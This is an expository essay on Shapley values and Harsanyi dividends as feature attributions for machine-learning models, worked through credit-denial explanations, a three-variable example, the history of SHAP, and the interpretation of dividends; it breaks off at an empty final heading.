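# Shapley values and Harsanyi dividends: crediting a model's output to its inputs, and what single-variable scores miss

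## The attribution problem and cooperative games

A feature attribution assigns each input variable of a machine-learning model a number for how much it contributed to the model's output. The most popular methods for computing these numbers borrow from cooperative game theory, the part of mathematics that studies players who produce something together and then have to share it. In 1953, Lloyd Shapley published a rule for sharing that gives each player one number, now called the Shapley value. John Harsanyi generalised it ten years later using what are now called Harsanyi dividends, which assign a number to every group of players, including pairs and triples as well as individuals. Much of the current use of Shapley values on models goes back to the SHAP software, which began with Lundberg and Lee's *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017).

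Shapley values and Harsanyi dividends are both computed from a cooperative game. To treat a trained model as a game, one must first decide what the model should output when some of its inputs are missing.

### A declined applicant

Consumer credit illustrates the problem well because the law calls for an attribution. A US lender that turns down an application must give its reasons or tell the applicant of the right to request them. Under *Comment for 1002.9*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation of the rule, the lender must disclose the principal reasons, and a list of more than four is unlikely to help the applicant. Lenders may choose among several methods of picking the reasons. One is to compare the applicant's score on each factor with the average among applicants who only just passed, and name the factors where the applicant fell furthest short.

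This works if every factor has its own score, as it does on a traditional scorecard. Each category of utilisation (the share of available credit in use), late payment or file age carries a fixed number of points, and the total is their sum. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) point out in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* that a utilisation of 85 per cent therefore gets the same value in a fifteen-year file with no late payments as in a two-year file with recent past-due accounts. Gradient-boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees, let the effect of utilisation depend on the rest of the record. That is much of their appeal, but it leaves the lender without a fixed number of points for each factor.

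Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, put the lender's problem in a form that fits any model. Let f be the model's output in log odds, the logarithm of the probability of default divided by the probability of no default. Pick a reference applicant A whom the model would accept, and compare the declined applicant D with A. The task is to split the difference f(D) − f(A) among the variables. For a linear model this takes one line: a variable with coefficient b contributes b times the difference between D's value and A's value. Now add a single product term, b₁₂x₁x₂. The difference then contains

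b₁₂(x₁ᴰx₂ᴰ − x₁ᴬx₂ᴬ),

and this amount belongs to both variables at once. Nothing in the model indicates how much of it to charge to each.

In their worked example, they trained a neural network on simulated credit-card data with ten predictors and declined anyone whose predicted probability of default exceeded 25 per cent. The reference applicant had a predicted probability of 1.6 per cent and one declined applicant had 29.4 per cent, a gap of 3.241 in log odds. Their method, a version of the Shapley value, assigned 1.928 of the gap to the age of the applicant's credit history and 1.010 to the number of credit inquiries in the past year, with small amounts for most of the rest. Three variables recording overdue payments got exactly zero because the two applicants had the same values for them. The ten numbers sum to 3.241, so the lender can treat them as shares of the gap.

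### Turning a model into a game

A cooperative game consists of a set of players and a value function v, which assigns a number v(S) to every subset S of the players, including the empty one. These subsets are called coalitions. The Harvard lecture notes *Feature Attribution* (Acharya and de Raaij, 2026) use a small parliament as an example. Three parties hold three, two and one seats, and a bill needs four votes. A coalition has value 1 if it can pass the bill and 0 if it cannot, so the largest party together with either of the others has value 1, while the two smaller parties together have value 0.

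The marginal contribution of player i to a coalition S that does not yet include i is the change in value when i joins:

v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S).

A player's marginal contribution depends on who is already in the coalition. The two-seat party contributes 1 when it joins the largest party and nothing when it joins the smallest. A marginal contribution can also be negative. In another example from the lecture notes, two students save $6 by sharing a taxi, but adding a third student requires a detour that wipes out the saving, so the third student's marginal contribution is −6. Acharya and de Raaij require v itself to be non-negative, which is natural when the players are dividing money. A model's output can be negative, so we must drop that condition here.

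For a model and one input, the players are the input variables and v(S) ought to be the output when only the variables in S are present. The trouble is that most models cannot run on half an input. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, make this the starting point of their survey: a model is not a coalitional game by default, and the analyst has to build the game. A present variable keeps the value it has in the input under explanation. For an absent variable the simplest rule is to substitute the value from a fixed reference input, the baseline. Write x for the input and r for the baseline, and

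v(S) = f(x on the variables in S, r on all the others).

So v(all players) is the prediction for x, v(no players) is the prediction for r, and every coalition in between corresponds to a hybrid of x and r. Other rules average the output over values drawn from data. Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey attribution methods in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* and regard the value function as often the most consequential choice. Sudjianto and Burakov's credit simulation supports this view. For the same model and declined applicant, late payments were the largest contribution when the comparison group was a broad set of applicants who had narrowly passed, but revolving credit was the largest when the narrow passers had a payment history closer to the applicant's.

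The analyst also chooses the players. Sudjianto and Burakov treat credit limit, balance and utilisation as one player, because utilisation is balance divided by limit, and swapping one of the three without the others would produce a record that no applicant could have. This leaves six players and 2⁶ = 64 coalitions for each reference applicant, few enough to evaluate them all. They also subtract f(r) from every value so that the empty coalition is worth 0, which leaves every marginal contribution unchanged.

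### One prediction or a whole dataset

An attribution for a single prediction is local. A global attribution describes how much a model depends on each variable across a dataset. For a linear model, Chen and colleagues offer a variable's coefficient β as a global score and the product βx as a local one, for an input where the variable has the value x. (The product conceals a baseline of zero.)

A variable's global score can differ greatly from its contribution to one person's prediction. Nair and colleagues explain the prediction for a second declined applicant, who has several overdue accounts and a predicted default probability of 85.8 per cent. When they treat the overdue-payment variables as one group, it accounts for 75.7 per cent of this applicant's gap and none of the first applicant's. A global score would cover both applicants with a single number, which might help someone auditing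 the model but would be useless in a letter to either applicant.

Global versions of the game change only the value function. One, which Nair and colleagues credit to Art Owen, sets v(S) to the variance of the model's expected output given the variables in S, so a variable gets credit for making the predictions vary. Another bases v(S) on accuracy. *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (2020) introduced a method of this type called SAGE, which gives each variable a share of the model's predictive power. The shares add up to the expected loss from giving everyone the same average prediction, minus the model's expected loss, as stated in *iSAGE* (2023), which presents a version for data streams.

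Variance ignores whether the predictions are right, so a corrupted variable that changes them a lot can score high on variance and badly on accuracy. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) note in *Explaining by Removing* that SAGE scores, which are global, are averages of local scores, provided the local game measures the loss on each example and not the prediction itself. Most of the theory can therefore be worked out on a single prediction.

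### An example with three variables

Take a model with three inputs, each equal to 1 if present and 0 if absent:

f = 2a + b + 4ab − 3bc + 6abc

The input to explain is (1, 1, 1) and the baseline is (0, 0, 0). Substituting ones and zeros gives the whole game.

| Coalition | Value v |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| a | 2 |
| b | 1 |
| c | 0 |
| a, b | 7 |
| a, c | 2 |
| b, c | −2 |
| a, b, c | 10 |

An attribution has to account for the difference of 10 − 0 = 10. With a real model, the formula would be unknown or too long to be useful, and an analyst would have only the table, obtained by running the model on eight hybrid inputs. Here we know the formula, so we can check where each number comes from.

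Whether c raises or lowers the output depends on which variables are already in the coalition. Its marginal contribution is 0 when it joins the empty coalition or a alone, −3 when it joins b alone, and +3 when it joins a and b together, because the term 6abc then outweighs −3bc. The marginal contributions of a and b also vary, from 2 to 12 for a and from −2 to 8 for b.

### Two obvious scores, and why they do not add up

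The quickest way to score a variable is to switch it on alone, which gives v({i}) − v(no players). Another is to switch it off from the full input, which gives v(all players) − v(all players except i), the leave-one-out score. Covert and colleagues fit 26 explanation methods into a common scheme and find both approaches in regular use. Scoring each variable with a model that uses only that variable is an example of the first. The leave-one-out group is larger and includes occlusion (blanking out part of an image), permutation tests (shuffling one variable's values across the dataset) and ablation (retraining the model without the variable). All of these methods need little computation because the number of coalitions they examine grows in proportion to the number of variables, whereas the full table of coalition values doubles in length with every variable added.

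On the example they give the following.

| Score | a | b | c | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each variable alone | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Leave-one-out | 12 | 8 | 3 | 23 |

Neither sum is 10. A variable on its own triggers only the terms that contain no other variable, 2a and b, so the joint terms, worth 4 − 3 + 6 = 7 in total, are credited to no variable. Leave-one-out overcounts the joint terms instead. Switching off a removes every term that contains a, worth 2 + 4 + 6 = 12, and switching off b removes 4ab and 6abc again. The scores count each two-variable term twice and the three-variable term three times, so they sum to 3 + 2 × (4 − 3) + 3 × 6 = 23. In a model with no joint terms, the two rows would be identical and both would sum to the model's output, which is why the attribution problem hardly arises for a scorecard.

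Leave-one-out scores can sum to less than the total or more than it. Sudjianto and Burakov prove this for a game in which a coalition's value is the evidence about default that its variables carry. Suppose two variables in a credit record are copies of the same late-payment flag. Removing either one loses no information, so both score zero even though the late payment matters. Suppose instead that two variables behave like independent coin tosses, and the risk of default depends only on whether they differ. Neither is informative alone, so removing either one destroys all the evidence. Each then gets credit for the whole amount, and the scores sum to twice the total.

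Rescaling does not always repair the scores. Multiplying the leave-one-out row by 10/23 gives about 5.2, 3.5 and 1.3, which sum to 10. But the duplicated flags both score zero, and multiplying by any factor leaves them at zero. Rescaling the other row leaves c at 0, even though removing c from the full input lowers the output by 3.

The scores are still correct as measurements. Returning input a to its baseline does lower this prediction by 12. But the lender asked how to divide a gap of 10 among the inputs, and 12 is a poor choice for a's share because it is more than the whole gap.

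Adding the variables one at a time always produces shares with the right total, because the steps lead from v(no players) to v(all players) with nothing skipped or repeated. In the order a, b, c, the steps are 2 for a, 5 for b and 3 for c. In the order c, b, a, they are 0 for c, −2 for b and 12 for a. Both sets sum to 10, but each variable's share changes with the order because the variable that completes a joint term is credited with all of it. The model gives no reason to prefer one order, so Shapley averages each variable's share over all the orders.

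## The Shapley value

Let n be the number of players. They can join in n! = n × (n − 1) × … × 1 different orders. For any one order, let Pᵢ be the set of players who come before player i. The Shapley value of i is then

φᵢ = (1/n!) Σ [v(Pᵢ ∪ {i}) − v(Pᵢ)],

where the sum runs over all n! orders. Datta, Sen and Zick (2016), in *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence*, picture players who walk into a room one at a time. Each collects whatever they add to the value of the group already inside, and the Shapley value is the payment a player can expect when the order is random.

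The three variables in the example can be added in six orders. In the order b, c, a, for instance, b raises the value from 0 to 1, c lowers it to −2, and a raises it to 10, so their contributions are 1, −3 and 12.

| Order | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| a, c, b | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| b, a, c | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| b, c, a | 12 | 1 | −3 |
| c, a, b | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| c, b, a | 12 | −2 | 0 |
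| Average | 6 | 3.5 | 0.5 |

Every row sums to 10, so the averages do too. The table also contains both of the obvious scores that failed to add up. Variable a arrives first in two rows, where its contribution is its score alone, 2, and last in two rows, where its contribution is its leave-one-out score, 12. With three variables, the average gives each of these scores a third of the weight, and the remaining third goes to the contributions a makes when it arrives in the middle.

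### Where the weights come from

Some of the rows repeat a calculation. Variable a collects 2 in both orders that start with a, because a marginal contribution depends only on who is already in the room. One can therefore sort the orders by the coalition S that player i finds on arrival. The |S| players inside could have come in |S|! orders, and the n − |S| − 1 players still outside can follow in (n − |S| − 1)! orders. So i meets exactly S in |S|!(n − |S| − 1)! of the n! orders, and the average becomes

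φᵢ = Σ [|S|!(n − |S| − 1)!/n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum now runs over every coalition S that does not contain i. With three players the weight is 1/3 for the empty coalition, 1/6 for each single player and 1/3 for the pair. For c this gives

(1/3) × 0 + (1/6) × 0 + (1/6) × (−3) + (1/3) × 3 = 0.5,

as before. The second form needs far fewer terms. The ten predictors in the credit example can join in 3,628,800 orders, but they form only 1,024 coalitions.

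Datta and colleagues interpret a coalition's weight as the probability of drawing it by first choosing a size between 0 and n − 1, with every size equally likely, and then choosing a coalition of that size, again with equal chances. The sizes are equally likely because a player in a random order is equally likely to arrive in any position. Each coalition of medium size gets little weight because there are so many of them. With ten variables, the empty coalition has a weight of 1/10, while each of the 126 coalitions of four other variables has a weight of 1/1,260.

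Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described the value as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". Here "at random" means that the players join in a random order. If all coalitions are equally likely instead, the result is the Banzhaf index, a measure of voting power that Datta and colleagues review as an alternative. In the example it gives 5.5, 3 and 0, which sum to only 8.5. Each of the three variables then joins the empty coalition with probability 1/4. No random order can produce these probabilities, because one variable must always come first, so the three must sum to 1.

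Roth writes in *Introduction to the Shapley Value* that Shapley, in 1953, proposed putting a number on the value of playing a game, which is a slightly different problem from the lender's. The number was a judgement about a player's prospects before the game began, and a player who does not know who will already have joined has a reason to average over the possibilities. A model receives all its inputs at once, so the random order is a way to treat the variables evenly and does not describe anything that happens inside the model. The case for applying the Shapley value to models rests largely on Shapley's proof that no other rule meets a short list of conditions.

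### The linear case

For a linear model the average is unnecessary. Suppose that

f(x) = b + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ

and that v(S) is the model's expected output when only the variables in S are known. If the variables are independent, the known ones carry no information about the others, so each absent variable contributes its coefficient times its mean, E[xⱼ]. When variable i joins a coalition, wᵢE[xᵢ] turns into wᵢxᵢ and nothing else changes. The marginal contribution is the same for every coalition, so it is also the Shapley value:

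φᵢ = wᵢ(xᵢ − E[xᵢ]).

The same argument applies to any model that adds up one term per variable, such as a scorecard. The Shapley value of a factor is then the applicant's points minus the average points in the comparison group. If that group consists of applicants who only just passed, US rules already list this comparison as one way for lenders to choose their reasons. I think this agreement explains much of the method's appeal, because it matches the accepted answer where there is one and still gives an answer when the lender replaces the scorecard with boosted trees. For logistic regression, which is linear in the log odds, the formula holds for the log odds but generally fails for the probability, where the effect of each term depends on the others.

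Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, made a similar comparison with Naive Bayes, a classifier that treats the variables as independent within each class. The logarithm of its output splits into one term per variable, and these terms provide a built-in explanation. Their example was a woman travelling third class on the Titanic. The model estimated her chance of survival at 67 per cent, compared with 32 per cent for passengers in general. Her sex accounted for the increase, while her class lowered the estimate and being an adult lowered it slightly. Allowing for the logarithm, the Shapley values were very similar to the built-in explanation. The method also worked on a neural network, which has no built-in explanation. The network's estimate of her chance of survival was lower because travelling third class reduced it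 much more.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* calls the linear formula Linear SHAP and credits it to Štrumbelj and Kononenko. It gives b as the starting value to which one adds the scores. This is a mistake unless the terms wⱼE[xⱼ] sum to zero, because the starting value and the scores add up to the prediction only if the starting value is the model's average output, b + w₁E[x₁] + … + wₙE[xₙ].

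### From regression to SHAP

According to Pintér's *Regression games*, Chevan and Sutherland used the Shapley value in 1991 without recognising it, to divide R², the share of an outcome's variance that a regression accounts for, among the predictors. Stufken identified it a year later. Lipovetsky and Conklin (2001), in *Analysis of regression in game theory approach*, arrived at the same division without knowing the earlier papers. They were addressing correlated predictors, which can make coefficients misleading and give an apparently useful predictor a negative share of R². In their game, v(S) is the R² of a regression on the variables in S alone. Adding a predictor never worsens a least-squares fit, so no marginal contribution is negative, and therefore no Shapley share is negative.

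In an example from Pintér, three predictors together account for 0.4 of the variance in the outcome. The first is uncorrelated with the outcome, so it accounts for none of the variance alone. But it is correlated with the second predictor, and adding it to a regression on the second raises the share of variance explained from 1/4 to 1/3. The Shapley values are about 0.022, 0.168 and 0.210, so the first predictor gets a small share for making another one more useful.

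Štrumbelj and Kononenko applied the Shapley value to a single prediction, whereas R² is computed over a whole dataset. They divided the gap between the model's probability for one class and its average probability over all combinations of input values, weighted equally. In a version from the year before, they had retrained the model for each coalition, but the new version needed only the existing model's outputs.

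They were trying to fix methods that masked one variable at a time, which had the same trouble as leave-one-out with the duplicated late-payment flags. In a model that computes "x₁ OR x₂", for instance, both inputs score zero when both are 1. With coalitions, the expected output is 3/4 when neither input is known and 1 as soon as one of them is. Whichever input arrives first collects 1/4 and the other collects nothing, so each has a Shapley value of 1/8. (Their own derivation split each joint effect equally among the variables involved, and they then proved that the result was the Shapley value.)

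Datta and colleagues describe another case of the same problem. Their toy classifier accepts only people who are old and have a high income, so changing just one of the two inputs does not change the result for someone young and poor. They found a similar pattern in a model trained on real data to predict income. Changing one input at a time had no influence on the classification of more than half of the 19,537 people they examined.

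Their value function replaces the variables in S with random values and measures how much some quantity changes. A coalition here contains the variables that have been removed, rather than those that are present as usual. This doesn't change the Shapley values, because reversing any order of removal gives an order of arrival. The quantity can be one person's classification, as in Štrumbelj and Kononenko's work, a group's acceptance rate, or the difference between two groups' rates. The group measures make the method useful for investigating discrimination. Suppose a moving company's hiring model accepts few women. If randomising gender doesn't change the women's acceptance rate but randomising their recorded lifting ability raises it, then the model is relying on lifting ability.

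Lundberg and Lee's contribution in 2017 was partly to notice how many methods were already giving answers of the same kind. The forerunner of their paper, *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), called the scores "expectation Shapley" values. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* renamed them SHAP values and defined them as shares of the gap between a prediction and the model's average prediction, with v(S) as the expected output given the values of the variables in S. It lists six existing methods whose explanations all have the form

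g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + … + φₙzₙ,

where zᵢ is 1 if variable i is present and 0 if it is absent.

Three of the six already used Shapley's formula: Shapley regression values, Štrumbelj and Kononenko's sampling method, and Datta and colleagues' method. Lundberg and Lee describe the regression values as dividing a single prediction, but according to Pintér, Lipovetsky and Conklin divide R². The other three came from outside game theory. LIME runs the model on altered copies of the input and fits a simple linear model to the results. DeepLIFT works backwards through a neural network to divide the difference between its output on the actual input and its output on a reference input. Layer-wise relevance propagation amounts to DeepLIFT with every neuron's reference activation set to zero.

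The six methods can give different scores even though the scores have the same form. Lundberg and Lee proved that, once the analyst has decided what absence means, the Shapley values are the only scores of this form that satisfy three conditions. LIME's usual settings produce different scores, which therefore violate at least one of the conditions. Lundberg and Lee also worked out which settings make LIME's regression return Shapley values, and this became a standard way to estimate them. SHAP therefore unified the methods by giving them a common target, the Shapley values, which some of them had not been computing.

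### How to read a score

A variable's Shapley score is its share of the gap between the model's output and the baseline output, in the units of the output. In the three-variable example the gap is 10, and b's share is 3.5. Switching b on changes the output by 1, 5, 8 or −2, depending on which other variables are present, so b's score does not equal the effect of switching b on in any of these cases.

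For the declined applicant in the credit example, the age of the credit history accounted for 1.928 of the gap of 3.241 in log odds. This Shapley value is an average over many hybrids of the two applicants, most of which also differ from the declined applicant's record in several other ways. An older credit history alone might therefore have lowered the log odds by a different amount, which the lender can find by running the model on the hybrid that changes only that variable.

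Even in a linear model, where returning a variable to its mean changes the output by exactly its score, the score is a poor guide to the effect of other changes. Suppose each credit inquiry adds 0.3 to the log odds of default and the average applicant has two. An applicant with two inquiries gets a score of zero for them, but a third inquiry would still add 0.3, the variable's coefficient.

The scores also don't show whether the model is right. Štrumbelj and Kononenko trained a logistic regression on data whose class depended on whether an odd number of three inputs were 1. Logistic regression cannot represent that rule, and the scores showed no significant influence from any input, including the three that determined the class. Štrumbelj and Kononenko also overfit a support vector machine, a more flexible model, to data in which every input was irrelevant, and the scores reflected the false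 patterns it had learned. In both cases, the scores accurately described what the model had learned.

In another of Štrumbelj and Kononenko's examples, a model predicted that a patient's breast cancer would probably not return, mostly because few of her lymph nodes had tested positive. Her oncologist can learn from the score why this prediction is better than the model's average, but not whether the cancer itself depends on the nodes in that way. The score would be the same if the model were wrong about that.

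## Harsanyi dividends

In the three-variable example, a has a Shapley value of 6, but switching on a alone raises the output by only 2. The other 4 is a's share of effects that also need b or c. Harsanyi dividends measure these joint effects directly. Each coalition's dividend is the part of its value that its smaller subsets do not account for.

### Two ways to compute a dividend

Write d(S) for the dividend of coalition S. The dividend of the empty coalition is v(no players), which is 0 in the example. For any other coalition,

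d(S) = v(S) − Σ d(T),

where the sum runs over the proper subsets T of S, meaning every subset except S itself. The definition is recursive, but each step needs only the dividends of smaller coalitions, so one can start with the single variables and work up.

| Coalition | Value | Sum of smaller dividends | Dividend |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| b | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| c | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a, b | 7 | 2 + 1 = 3 | 4 |
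| a, c | 2 | 2 + 0 = 2 | 0 |
| b, c | −2 | 1 + 0 = 1 | −3 |
| a, b, c | 10 | 2 + 1 + 0 + 4 + 0 − 3 = 4 | 6 |

The seven dividends sum to 10, the whole difference between the prediction and the baseline output.

A second formula skips the intermediate steps. Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier (2025), in *Beyond Shapley Values*, credit it to Harsanyi's paper of 1963:

d(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) v(T).

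Here T runs over all subsets of S, including S itself and the empty coalition. The signs alternate with the size of T, a pattern known as inclusion–exclusion. For all three variables it gives

10 − (7 + 2 − 2) + (2 + 1 + 0) − 0 = 6,

as before.

The two definitions always agree. The recursive one requires the dividends of all subsets of S, including S itself, to sum to v(S). Only one set of dividends can meet this requirement for every S, because v(S) and the dividends of S's smaller subsets determine the dividend of S. The second formula therefore gives the same dividends if its results also sum to v(S) for every S. In that sum over all subsets T of S, the value v(R) of a coalition R appears once for every T that contains R, with a plus sign if T has an even number of players more than R and a minus sign if the number is odd. If R is S, the only such T is S itself, and the sign is plus.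 If R is smaller, some player i is in S but not in R, and each T without i can be paired with the same T plus i. The two terms in each pair have opposite signs and cancel, so the sum is v(S).

For a pair, the formula has a simple meaning. Its four terms can be grouped as

[v(a, b) − v(b)] − [v(a) − v(no players)] = 6 − 2 = 4.

The dividend of a and b is the amount by which b's presence raises a's marginal contribution, or equivalently the amount by which a's presence raises b's, since the formula treats the two alike. The dividend of all three variables is the amount by which c's presence increases b's effect on a's marginal contribution. Here, b raises that contribution by 4 when c is absent and by 10 (from 2 to 12) when c is present, so the dividend is 10 − 4 = 6.

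### Why the dividends match the formula

The model in the example was f = 2a + b + 4ab − 3bc + 6abc. The dividends equal its coefficients and are zero for the two terms it lacks. Because each input is 1 and each baseline value is 0, a term such as 4ab contributes its full coefficient when all its variables are present and nothing otherwise. The value of a coalition is therefore the sum of the coefficients of the terms whose variables all belong to it. The dividends satisfy the same equations, which have only one solution, so they must equal the coefficients.

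The match is less direct with other input values or baselines. If the input value of a were 3, the term 2a would give a dividend of 6. A nonzero baseline would shift part of a product term into the dividends of smaller coalitions.

Most models have no such formula, but their games always do. Let zᵢ be 1 if variable i is present and 0 if it is absent. For any coalition S of present variables, v(S) is the sum of the dividends of all coalitions, each multiplied by the z's of that coalition's members. SHAP explanations have the same form without the product terms, so they must include every joint effect in the coefficients of single variables.

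### Unanimity games

Game theorists reach the same result without polynomials. For a coalition T, the unanimity game u_T has the value 1 whenever all the members of T are present and 0 whenever any of them is missing. Players outside T make no difference. Three players form seven non-empty coalitions, so there are seven unanimity games, and the example is a weighted sum of five of them:

v = 2u_a + u_b + 4u_ab − 3u_bc + 6u_abc.

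In general, any game in which the empty coalition is worth 0 can be written as a weighted sum of unanimity games in exactly one way. *On Harsanyi Dividends and Asymmetric Values* (Dehez, 2015) traces this result to Shapley's 1953 paper. The weights are the dividends, although the name came later. They are unique because each coalition's value determines its weight once the weights of its smaller subsets are known. For a single player i, the only unanimity game with a non-zero value for the coalition {i} is i's own, so its weight must be v({i}). For a pair, only the pair's game and its two members' games are non-zero. The members' weights are already fixed, so the pair's value determines the remaining weight. The same reasoning fixes the weights for triples and larger coalitions, and its steps match the recursive definition. Most models give the empty coalition a non-zero value, which has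 to be subtracted from every coalition's value first.

In the small parliament, the largest party needs one of the two others to pass a bill, so each of the two pairs that include it has a dividend of 1. Passing the bill is still worth only 1 when all three parties vote together, so their dividend is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. Every coalition without the largest party has a dividend of zero. Dehez states the general rule that if j never contributes anything unless i is present, the dividend is zero for every coalition that contains j but not i.

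Calculating dividends from coalition values is an example of Möbius inversion. The original formula, from number theory, recovers a function of the whole numbers from its sums over the divisors of each number. Il Idrissi and colleagues cite a 1964 paper by Gian-Carlo Rota for the generalisation to subsets. A simple example of inversion is working out monthly sales from year-to-date totals, each of which includes all the earlier months. For coalitions, v(S) is the total, and the dividends of the subsets of S are the entries that add up to it.

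### What Harsanyi wanted dividends for

Dividends come from Harsanyi's work on bargaining. According to Dehez, he introduced them in 1959 as amounts that a coalition distributes among its members. Harsanyi (1963), in *A simplified bargaining model for the n-person cooperative game*, used them to extend the Shapley value to situations where the players cannot simply pay each other. Salamanca (2018), in *A Generalization of the Harsanyi NTU Value to Games with Incomplete Information*, describes Harsanyi's model as one in which the players in each coalition negotiate over its dividends.

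Suppose first that a, b and c are three people and the values are in dollars. Alone they would earn 2, 1 and 0. Together a and b can earn 4 more than they would separately, so each receives a dividend of 2. Together b and c earn 3 less than they would separately, so each loses 1.50. All three together produce another 6, or 2 each. Person a ends up with 6, b with 3.50 and c with 0.50, and these are the Shapley values. The dividends also determine what each person would receive in a smaller group. Without c, a would receive 4 and b would receive 3, which add up to the 7 that the two can earn together.

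The problem is harder when people bargain over things that they cannot convert into money and transfer. A coalition then has a set of possible outcomes, each giving every member some level of utility, instead of a single total to divide. *The Harsanyi Value* (Hart, 1994) sets out Harsanyi's solution formally. Each player has a weight that converts their utility to a common scale, and on that scale all members of a coalition receive the same dividend from it. A player's payoff in any coalition is the sum of their dividends from all its subsets that include them. No coalition may choose an outcome if another possible outcome would give all its members more. Finally, the weights must be such that the whole group's outcome maximises the weighted sum of everyone's utility. The solution reduces to the Shapley value when utility is transferable, like money, and to John Nash's earlier bargaining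 solution when there are only two players.

Shapley proposed a simpler solution to the same problem in 1969, and it has received more attention than Harsanyi's. In *Nontransferable Utility Games and Markets*, Hart returned to Harsanyi's solution because two published examples had cast doubt on Shapley's, and he found that Harsanyi's avoided the difficulties.

A model's output is a single number in fixed units, so an analyst doesn't need the weights or the sets of outcomes. Dividends are calculated the same way, but the argument for splitting them equally applies less well, because it was about people with similar claims to a joint gain and input variables have no such claims.

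### The Shapley value splits each dividend equally

For money, Harsanyi's procedure gives each member of a coalition an equal part of its dividend. The result is the Shapley value in every game, not only in the example:

φᵢ = Σ d(T)/|T|,

where the sum runs over all the coalitions T that contain i.

The proof uses the random orders that define the Shapley value. Suppose player i joins the set P of players who have already arrived. The value before i arrives is the sum of the dividends of all subsets of P, and the value afterwards is the sum for all subsets of P ∪ {i}. The difference, i's marginal contribution, is the sum of the dividends of the coalitions that i completes, meaning those that contain i and whose other members are all in P. So in any order, the dividend of a coalition T goes entirely to the member of T who arrives last. When all orders are equally likely, each of the |T| members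 is last with probability 1/|T|, so on average each receives d(T)/|T|.

In the order b, c, a, for example, b receives its own dividend of 1. Then c receives its own dividend plus that of the coalition of b and c, which is 0 − 3 = −3. Finally, a receives the dividends of all the remaining coalitions, which is 2 + 4 + 0 + 6 = 12. These match the contributions in the table of orders. The equal split replaces all six orders with one short sum per variable.

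| Coalition | Dividend | Share of a | Share of b | Share of c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 2 | | |
| b | 1 | | 1 | |
| c | 0 | | | 0 |
| a, b | 4 | 2 | 2 | |
| a, c | 0 | 0 | | 0 |
| b, c | −3 | | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| a, b, c | 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Shapley value | 10 | 6 | 3.5 | 0.5 |

Equal splitting predates the term "dividend". According to Dehez, Shapley's 1953 derivation started with the equal split and obtained the weighted average of marginal contributions from it.

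The other scores for a variable also differ only in how they treat joint dividends. Scoring a variable alone gives it none of them, and leave-one-out gives it all of them in full. The Banzhaf index, which makes all coalitions equally likely, gives each member of a coalition T its dividend multiplied by the chance that the other members are all present. That chance is 1/2 for a pair and 1/4 for a coalition of three. The three members of the largest coalition in the example together receive 3/4 of its dividend of 6, which leaves out 1.5, so the Banzhaf scores sum to 8.5 rather than 10.

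The theorem also settles the product term that made the lender's problem hard. Let Δ₁ and Δ₂ be the differences between the declined applicant D and the reference applicant A in the two variables. The change in the term b₁₂x₁x₂ is

b₁₂x₂ᴬΔ₁ + b₁₂x₁ᴬΔ₂ + b₁₂Δ₁Δ₂.

The piece with Δ₁ alone is the first variable's dividend, the piece with Δ₂ alone is the second's, and only b₁₂Δ₁Δ₂ is joint. Splitting the joint piece in half gives the first variable b₁₂Δ₁(x₂ᴬ + Δ₂/2), which is b₁₂ times its own change times the average of the second variable's two values. The lender could split the joint piece differently and the scores would still add up to the same total, so the equal split needs a separate justification.

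### Positive, negative and zero dividends

Logical functions show what the sign of a dividend can mean. Let x and y be two inputs, both equal to 1, with a baseline of 0. "x AND y" outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, while "x OR y" outputs 1 if at least one is.

| Function | Dividend of x | Dividend of y | Dividend of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| x + y | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| x AND y | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| x OR y | 1 | 1 | −1 |
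| x AND NOT y | 1 | 0 | −1 |

With AND, neither input alone changes the output, so the whole output is a joint effect and the pair has a dividend of 1. With OR, each input is enough by itself and has a dividend of 1. These add up to 2, but the output is only 1, so the pair has a dividend of −1 to correct the double counting. This also explains why the duplicated late-payment flags both had a leave-one-out score of zero. Removing one flag removes both its own dividend of 1 and the pair's −1, which sum to zero.

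A negative dividend does not always indicate redundancy. In the last row of the table, y does nothing alone but cancels the effect of x, and the pair's dividend is −1, the same as for OR. A credit model might produce this number because two fields record the same missed payment, or because one field records a missed payment and another records that the bank later admitted a mistake. An analyst cannot tell which from the −1 alone, but the dividends of the single variables usually help, because redundant variables each have an effect alone, in the same direction. In the running example, b alone raises the output by 1, c alone does nothing, and together they lower it by 2, so c more than reverses b's effect.

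A dividend's sign is harder to interpret for larger coalitions. For "x OR y OR z", each single input has a dividend of 1, each pair has −1, and all three together have +1, because the pairs subtract too much. The three-way dividend is positive even though the inputs are redundant. In general, a coalition's dividend is its output minus the dividends of all the smaller coalitions within it, so it makes little sense to interpret it without them.

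Dividends can also be much larger than the output. Štrumbelj and Kononenko used a three-input example in which the output is 1 when an odd number of inputs are 1. Each input has a dividend of 1, each pair has −2, and all three together have 4. With ten inputs, the same rule gives the full coalition a dividend of −512, though the output is always 0 or 1. The dividends still sum to the change in output, but only because large positive and negative dividends cancel, and small errors in the measured values could easily swamp the result.

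A zero dividend means that a coalition's smaller subsets already account for its value. It does not rule out interactions in larger coalitions. In the example, the pair a and c has a dividend of zero, but the two variables affect each other through the term 6abc when b is present. A variable has no effect on any coalition only if every coalition that contains it has a dividend of zero. Dehez notes that this condition is also sufficient, so it is an exact test for a null player.

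### Dividing a dividend along a path

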